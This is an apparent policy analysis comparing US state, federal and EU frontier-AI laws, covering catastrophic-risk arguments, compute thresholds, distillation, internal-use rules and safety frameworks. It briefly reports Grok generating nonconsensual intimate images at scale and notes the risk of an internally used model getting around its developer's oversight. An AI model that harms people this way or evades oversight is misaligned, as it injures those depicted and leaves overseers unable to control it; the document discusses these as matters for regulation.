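Colorado is the clearest case. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, and to run risk management programs and assess their systems' effects. The legislature postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court, and a court order paused enforcement. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the act before it took effect. The replacement starts in January 2027, and Engine describes it as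 built around notice and disclosure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

Brennen and colleagues found that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination introduced in other states in 2025 failed. The first draft of Texas's AI law resembled Colorado's, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), but the version that passed dropped many of the duties for private companies. In New York, however, the Senate passed a bill like Colorado's in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly.

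The EU kept its broad rules but postponed them. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models, which already applied, stayed in place.

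Lawmakers have weakened both the frontier laws and Colorado's law on everyday harms, moving both toward disclosure, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that they have exchanged everyday harms for catastrophic ones. SB 53 requires far less than the vetoed SB 1047 would have, and Colorado's new law leaves out the duty of care. The frontier bills were weakened before passage, while Colorado's act was weakened after it had passed.

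States have also passed narrow laws about everyday harms faster than frontier laws. Brennen counts two states with companion chatbot laws in 2025 and 14 more such laws in the first half of 2026. In those six months, states passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI.

Federal pressure may explain part of the pattern. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but listed child safety and data centres among the subjects federal law should leave to the states. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators toward those subjects. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the same order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow their laws. The order can't have had that effect in Texas, which had enacted its narrowed law months earlier. Nor does federal pressure explain why frontier laws survived, because the administration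 opposed them as well.

A more likely explanation is that a frontier law applies to very few companies, and some of them accept it. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Engine. Colorado's original act would have applied to employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, each of which had its own reasons to oppose it.

The newest chatbot laws are not obviously less demanding than the frontier laws either. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that New York will prohibit a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour toward children from January 2027, including claims to be a real person. Under a California law signed in September 2026, chatbot developers have to examine the dangers their products pose to minors and document what they did to remove them. They also need an outside audit, which SB 53 does not require of frontier developers.

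## Arguments for and against singling out catastrophic harm

The case for writing the frontier laws around catastrophic harm, rather than discrimination, fraud or harm to children, has four premises. First, nobody can undo harm on this scale or pay for it afterwards, so the threat of lawsuits deters too little. Second, the causes lie with a few developers. Third, those developers hold most of the evidence about the danger. Fourth, a law limited to them burdens few firms, which makes it easier to pass. Senator Scott Wiener, some of the developers, and the working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 have each argued for parts of this case.

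### Harm that nobody can pay for

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, though they noted that experts disagree about how likely this is. They also doubted that courts alone could cope with a new technology. They cited the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that compromised 5% to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained.

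An example illustrates the point about deterrence. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cared only about that loss, it would not spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth 50 times its price to society.

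This argument concerns harms far larger than those in the state laws. The largest developers could probably pay for $1 billion in property damage. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe a settlement under which American tobacco companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Death is irreversible whether one person dies or 51 do. A defender of the laws could reply that the threshold only marks where the duties start, and that a company preparing for a disaster with 51 victims will also prepare for one with a million. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the threshold is set where it is for convenience.

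The premise also supports stronger laws than the ones that passed. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that SB 53 carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the possible loss of the whole company does not deter the developer in the example enough, adding a $1 million fine will not either. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments could also encourage insurance, which would make companies bear more of the cost of the risks they take.

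### How strong the evidence is

Bommasani and colleagues follow an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio in sorting AI risks by the strength of the evidence. The evidence of harm is clear for scams, nonconsensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. It is growing but still unclear for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Under this classification, California's list of catastrophic conduct mostly covers risks with weaker evidence.

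The usual reply is that waiting for proof could be disastrous. Measures adopted early may prove unnecessary, but if a model's abilities improve suddenly, it may be useless to adopt them later. Bommasani and colleagues add that people can know a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physics can predict what a bomb will do, while researchers have to run tests with actual beginners to learn whether a chatbot can help them make a virus.

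Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomized trial on this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training and a short course on using AI, but no protocols or help from the staff.

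The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could also have lowered the chance of success.

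The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% of the AI group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also left out some steps an attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

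These results are evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into virologists. One of those models was OpenAI's o3, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as outperforming 94% of expert virologists. Answering an expert's questions correctly is evidently different from guiding a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking the right questions.

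The evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led the White House to briefly consider a government review of the most capable models before release. Finding a vulnerability is still several steps from killing 50 people, but the risk is much harder to call hypothetical than it was when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

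### Whether the danger comes from a few developers

In his veto message, the best-known attack on this premise, Newsom objected that small models can be dangerous too and that the setting in which a model is used matters. He saw the key question as whether to regulate by a model's cost and computation or by the risks the system actually poses. He also worried that the bill would hold back innovation that benefits the public.

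His point about small models has some support. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a 2022 study by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals that looked at whether AI for drug discovery could help design chemicals resembling the nerve agent VX. Such a tool need not be a general-purpose model, let alone one of the largest.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi answered the point about settings. He argued that the alternative to making developers build models safely is to let them build unsafe ones and then tell people how they may use them, which nobody can enforce. This is persuasive for a model that anyone can use for almost anything, but less so for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect. The argument also doesn't address the problem of small models. A better answer to that problem is that a legislature can pass a law on large models and still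 pass another on small ones, although Newsom could still reply that, until it did, the public would feel safer than it was.

### Who holds the evidence

Bommasani and colleagues argue that frontier developers "possess the most holistic information" about what their models can do and how those models might cause harm. They compare the developers to tobacco companies, which publicly emphasized doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. They are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

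This is a good argument for making developers disclose what they know, but it does not justify singling out catastrophic harm. A developer may know just as much about its chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers as about the chatbot's ability to explain a pathogen. The premise does help explain why the frontier laws do not cover discrimination in hiring, since the employer has the records of who applied and who got the job.

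Disclosure also depends on companies being honest. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case that companies' claims need independent verification, but California's law requires only disclosure and leaves outside evaluation optional.

### Gradual harms and present ones

Some harms would never meet a single-incident test, however large they became. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, caused by one abrupt event, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock. In her main scenario, AI spreads manipulation and surveillance for years, puts many people out of work and erodes their rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and governments that have lost the public's trust cannot restore order. California's definition might cover the cyberattack but would not cover the earlier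 harms that made it so destructive.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This reply is weaker, because the need for such monitoring does not show that it can be built. It would also be hard to turn her concern into a duty for one company, because a developer cannot measure its own share of a decline in public trust as easily as it can test whether its model helps with weapons.

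Her scenario illustrates how a collapse could happen but does not estimate how likely one is. She does not reject rules for frontier developers, and she proposes central oversight of advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share their findings, somewhat as financial regulators do. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a related argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They argued that the present harms of AI can make other existential risks worse, so present harms and existential risks are less separate than people tend to assume.

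Other harms are sudden and have already occurred. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mentions Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced nonconsensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. One large developer and its platform caused the harm, which is consistent with the argument for frontier laws. But each image was a separate act that harmed one or a few people, and none damaged property in the ordinary sense, so the harm does not fit the American definition of catastrophic risk.

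A defender can answer that other laws deal with such images, and in the United States that is largely true. Deepfakes were the most common subject of state AI laws in 2025, and the main federal AI law is about intimate images. This answer is weaker for large-scale discrimination. Hacker and colleagues describe how one biased model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once, because many companies build their products on it. A law that makes each employer responsible for its own decisions can miss a fault in a model that they all bought from the same supplier.

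Much the same disagreement arose during the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The third draft, of March 2025, required companies to assess four specified risks and listed others, including risks to fundamental rights, for them to consider. Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that this made optional something the act required. Both sides could cite the act's definition of systemic risk, because it names fundamental rights but covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too.

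Hacker and colleagues think that limiting the definition to the most advanced models is a mistake. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to address risks including harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors. The final Code of Practice was a compromise, since it required companies to look for risks to fundamental rights but let them judge first whether any was systemic.

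### Narrow laws and light laws

Supporters of SB 53 stressed how little it would burden most companies. Wiener said it did not require the same level of reporting from startups, according to VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, praised the law for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed it as a step toward harmonization with the federal government.

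Such praise makes some people suspect that companies favour laws about catastrophe because these laws require little of them, and because a rule about a disaster that may never happen is easier to comply with than a rule about this year's products. KQED expressed this suspicion in the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The fourth premise is only half right. A narrow bill may be easier to pass than a broad one, but the evidence from California is that it also has to impose light requirements. SB 1047 and SB 53 were both about catastrophic harm and applied to few developers. SB 1047 would also have prohibited companies from releasing unreasonably risky models. KQED describes it as the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists that session, and it failed. SB 53 kept the subject, dropped the prohibition and became law.

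The AI Safety Newsletter attributes Newsom's veto to pressure from the industry and from national Democratic leaders, and KQED reports that the bill had worried Nancy Pelosi, among others. Newsom did not mention lobbying in his veto message, but a governor would be unlikely to give such a reason in public, so the omission proves little. Legal Dive reported that Wiener complained at the time that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

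The best defence of a light law is that a legislature can strengthen it later. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), and Illinois has already gone further by requiring an audit.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

Critics also claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*. A UK House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

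One version of the claim requires that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that the hype then distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step and offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news about existential risk affects public opinion. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British, they showed some participants five news items about existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later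 experiments, they also rated how likely and serious those outcomes were.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

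So people seem able to worry about both. But five headlines are little exposure, and a legislature, unlike a survey participant, has limited time and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

The legislatures that passed bills on catastrophic harm also passed bills on other AI harms. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" in the previous 30 days. Two of the AI laws he had recently signed protect performers from deepfakes of themselves, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. California's legislature later passed SB 53 and an audit requirement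 for chatbots that children use in the same two-year session. New York enacted its own chatbot rules for children in the same year that it amended the RAISE Act.

The frontier bills may still have taken time away from other AI bills. Legislators and their staff could have spent the weeks they gave to SB 1047 on a bill about automated hiring, and nobody can know what they would have written. But frontier laws were such a small share of the state AI laws of 2025 that they probably didn't crowd out many others. Most of the broad bills on discrimination failed in these years, but the businesses they would have covered would have had the same reasons to oppose them without any debate about catastrophic harm.

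## Which models and companies are covered

Legislators have used three methods to decide which models and companies a frontier law covers. A compute threshold selects models by the number of operations used to train them. A size test selects companies by their revenue or spending. Designation lets a regulator add a particular model that the general tests miss.

### Thresholds and tiers

The EU uses training compute and designation to decide which models its rules cover. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that regulators presume a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.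 The provider must then notify the AI Office but may argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results and the number of people and businesses using it. The Act has no revenue test, so a company with 30 employees and a model above the 10^25 threshold has the same basic duties as Google.

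The three US states use compute and company size. Their threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order and is ten times the EU's. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. No state official can designate a smaller model or company as covered. A company that doesn't train a frontier model has no duties under these laws, even if it is a bank with $50 billion in revenue.

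New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York's universities. California's law has neither limit, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers by both their total revenue and their total spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The $50 million revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year.

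A lab that has spent $5 billion of investors' money but has almost no revenue is not large under any of these tests. The earlier version of New York's law might well have covered it, because that version, according to Morrison Foerster, defined a large developer by compute. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test.

### Two models and four companies

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute with a short formula:

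compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the weights. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters go into the formula.

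Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of the American one. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds.

An annex to the Commission's guidelines describes an approach like this one and another based on hardware (European Commission (2025)). To illustrate the hardware method, suppose a company runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of their capacity. The chips will have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations after 90 days and will reach 10^26 after about 145 days. A company planning a run can therefore usually tell in advance which thresholds it will cross.

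The table shows how four imaginary developers of the larger model would fare under the American rules.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $10 million | $20 million | $800 million | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Growing lab | $300 million | $400 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
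| Software company | $700 million | $2 billion | $600 million | Large | Frontier developer |
| Technology giant | $50 billion | $140 billion | $60 billion | Large | Very large |

All four would have the EU's systemic-risk duties if they put either the larger or the smaller model on the EU market. If they had only the smaller model, none of them would have any duties under the American laws.

In California, the startup and the growing lab would have to publish a short report when they deploy the model, covering matters such as its intended uses. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. From the calendar year after its annual revenue passes $500 million, a developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of its risk assessments to the report, and give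 employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these summaries only from large developers, although Gluck's chart lists them as required of every frontier developer.

SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers. If the startup hid a critical safety incident, it would break the law but face no fine under the statute, though an employee could still sue it for retaliation. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also limits penalties for such violations to large developers. The FRONTIER Act would be harsher on the startup because any frontier developer that broke its transparency and reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

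The federal tiers reverse the states' treatment of the growing lab and the software company. Under the federal bill, the lab would need a published framework and an annual compliance audit, while the software company, with more than twice the lab's annual revenue, would need neither. Spending on AI is probably a better measure than revenue of how advanced a company's models are, though revenue better indicates whether the company can afford a compliance department.

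### Later fine-tuning

Developers usually continue to train a model after the main run. The American laws include this later computation in the total, whether it is used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modifications. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold during the second stage. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning, as well as the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

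The harder case is a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a startup takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and trains it further. The original training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the startup adds 10^24. The resulting model is probably still a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the startup has used only 1% of that amount. On the most natural reading, the startup is not a frontier developer. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the statutes count the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out.

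The EU has a more explicit rule for this case. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is 4 × 10^25 operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model becomes one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

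The fallback test is twelve times stricter in this example. A company that used 10^25 operations to modify the model would become a provider if it did not know the original figure, but not if it did. As a provider, it would have all the systemic-risk duties, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The original developer's secrecy could therefore increase another company's legal burden.

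### How many models exceed the thresholds

Developers rarely publish training compute, so any count relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Far fewer were above 10^26. One was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which Epoch estimated at 4 to 5 × 10^26. Both counts are almost certainly higher now.

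By contrast, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current model meets California's threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. That can't be right. Meta, which is unusually open about such figures, trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, more than a third of the threshold, for a model released in July 2024, over a year before Newsom signed SB 53.

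Brookings also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law. That is plausible but hard to reconcile with the claim about models, because the law covers a company only if it has at least begun training a frontier model.

Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size would still leave Grok 3 above the American threshold, but a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 could fall on either side of it. California's attorney general would need the company's own records to prove such a case.

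### Whether compute still tracks capability

A fixed threshold can become outdated in two ways. As the largest training runs grow, it covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028. Models with that capability would then fall outside the American laws but remain within the EU's threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, and many recent models do better on hard problems when given more time.

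California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law. The Department of Technology has to make yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets a company tell in advance whether it will be covered, but the result is hard for outsiders to verify. A test based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to the law's purpose, but a developer might not know the result until it had trained the model. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues,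 2026), lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, and the AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official would have to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, even though those advances are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold.

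The EU can also use designation to cover models that are more capable than their compute suggests, but this makes the law less predictable. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway in judging whether a model matches "the most advanced models", a standard that will change as the technology does. American developers have more certainty, but the public there depends more on legislators setting the right threshold and updating it in time.

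### Distilled and open-weight models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it gains some of the larger model's abilities with much less computation. Suppose the developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 model uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of text and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Writing the text takes about another 8 × 10^24, since generating a token requires only the two operations per parameter for prediction. Even counting both, the total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American one.

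The small model would therefore be outside the developer's safety framework in California unless the developer chose to include it. In the EU, the Commission could designate it. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 amendment removed that clause. Leaving out a distilled model may often be harmless because it is usually weaker than the original, but that depends on which abilities it has kept, and the amount of compute used doesn't show this.

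Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the main duties in either system. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the EU's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The US state laws have no open-source exemption, and publishing the weights counts as deployment under them. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model could count as a substantial modification, which would require the developer to publish a new report. This makes sense because people who download the weights can remove safeguards and the developer can't take the weights back.

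### Models used only inside the company

The state laws cover models that a company uses internally. A company can run a model this way for months before releasing it, or never release it. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months by default. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the state office must agree to it.

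SB 53 has developers submit these internal-use summaries to the state confidentially and exempts them from public records requests. Gluck's chart incorrectly lists them as part of the transparency reports that developers must publish. Those reports are due only when a developer deploys a model, and sharing the model with outside testers does not count as deployment. The public may therefore learn nothing about an unreleased model, even if the state has received several summaries of its risks.

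The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries from large developers. The outside body that assesses a very large developer's safety would also have to consider internal use.

The EU's rules are narrower for models used only inside a company. Most of the AI Act's duties for these models depend on a provider placing the model on the EU market, and the recitals exclude a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. CSIS's conclusion that the EU covers more models than any state law is true of released models, but a lab that used a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations only to speed up its own research could have duties in California and none in the EU. If the model also wrote the code for the lab's public chatbot, lawyers could disagree about whether that use was essential to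 the product.

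## The duties that recur across the rules

Most of what a frontier law requires of the developers it covers also appears in the other laws. CSIS found four duties in all nine of the texts it compared: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing a model's risks and reducing those risks. Eight of the texts include security measures, and seven include whistleblower protections.

CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal to represent the industry, rather than the frameworks of companies such as Google and OpenAI, because Anthropic published it during the debates over the main state bills and meant it to inform those debates. That makes the proposal easy to compare with a law. It also makes some agreement between the proposal and the laws likely, since the legislators may have read it.

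CSIS makes several mistakes about SB 53. It gives the starting date as January 2027, but the correct date is January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reports. CSIS says developers generally have to keep compliance documents for the life of a model plus five years. The only such duty in AGORA's copy of SB 53 is to keep, for five years, information removed from published documents. CSIS also calls sorting risks into tiers a common requirement, but SB 53 only allows it.

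SB 53 covers every frontier developer. The most important mistake is that CSIS presents it as covering only those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. However, California and New York impose all four shared duties only on large frontier developers. Neither state's law requires smaller ones to assess or reduce catastrophic risk, though they would have to do both if they put the same models on the European market.

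### Writing a framework and keeping to it

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters: use of standards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, review before release or extensive internal use, outside assessment, updates, security of unreleased weights, critical safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from internal use.

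The New York State Senate's text repeats the four verbs and the ten matters, with small changes. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters. Gluck thinks "handles" may signal a slightly greater expectation that the developer actually does these things, though the difference may have no practical effect. Her chart leaves out "in detail", but that phrase is probably the more useful addition, because it gives New York a reason to object to a framework that is accurate but lacks detail.

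Illinois based its law on those of California and New York and added requirements, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). The main addition is the yearly audit.

The FRONTIER Act also keeps the four verbs. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the framework to include information on how the developer "carries out" nine matters, most of them from California's list. An official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every item on the list. Those regulations could matter more than the list itself, because they might specify, for example, which tests a developer has to run for biological risk. New York's new office could perhaps do something similar with its power to issue regulations, but SB 53 gives no California agency the power to set minimum contents for frameworks.

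Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to "adopting a state-of-the-art" framework, and then to implementing and updating it. California imposes nearly the same duty in different words, and both systems require a review at least once a year. The frameworks differ in scope because the European one has to deal with systemic risk. A company that does not sign still has to meet the AI Act's duties, but it can try to do so without such a framework.

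### Assessing and reducing risk

CSIS lists assessment and mitigation as duties separate from the framework, but in California and New York they depend on it. A developer must describe in its framework how it sets thresholds and applies mitigations, and then do what it has described. Neither statute explicitly orders a developer to test a model or make it safer.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask every new model 500 questions about pathogens and to withhold any that answers more than 80% correctly. A competitor promises only that a senior manager will consider biological risk before each release. If the first developer skips the questions once, it has broken its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million. If the competitor never runs a test, the attorney general would have to argue that its framework does not really describe how it assesses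 anything. Gluck notes that neither law requires specific tests, which leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. The phrase "in detail" in New York's law would make the argument against the competitor somewhat easier there.

A developer therefore has a reason to promise little. The law also gives large developers a reason to do more, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they deploy a new frontier model. A developer that has assessed nothing will have an embarrassing gap in its report. But embarrassment is a weaker sanction than a fine, and most readers can't tell from a good summary whether the test it describes was any good.

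The federal list is clearer than California's about assessment but less clear about mitigation. It has a separate item on assessing whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, but no item on applying mitigations. A later item mentions reviewing "such mitigation", although no earlier item refers to any. This looks like a drafting slip, since the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. Given that definition, a company would have trouble persuading a court that it could leave mitigation out.

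The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and "assess and mitigate" the risks, whatever the provider's framework contains. A provider that fully follows a weak framework can therefore still break EU law. Signatories of the Code also commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art and to mitigations that keep systemic risks acceptable, though each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

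CSIS adds that a framework must at least include measures for intervening quickly when risk reaches unacceptable levels. SB 53 has no such item. Its closest one covers responding to critical safety incidents, when something has usually already gone wrong.

### What the public sees and what only a regulator sees

CSIS's claim of agreement is weakest on publication. California, New York and the federal bill all require a large developer to publish its whole framework on its website, apart from redactions. A signatory of the EU Code gives the AI Office its full framework but has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so a company could comply fully with the Code and publish almost nothing. CSIS mentions that some developers may publish a summary, but still counts publication as common to all nine texts.

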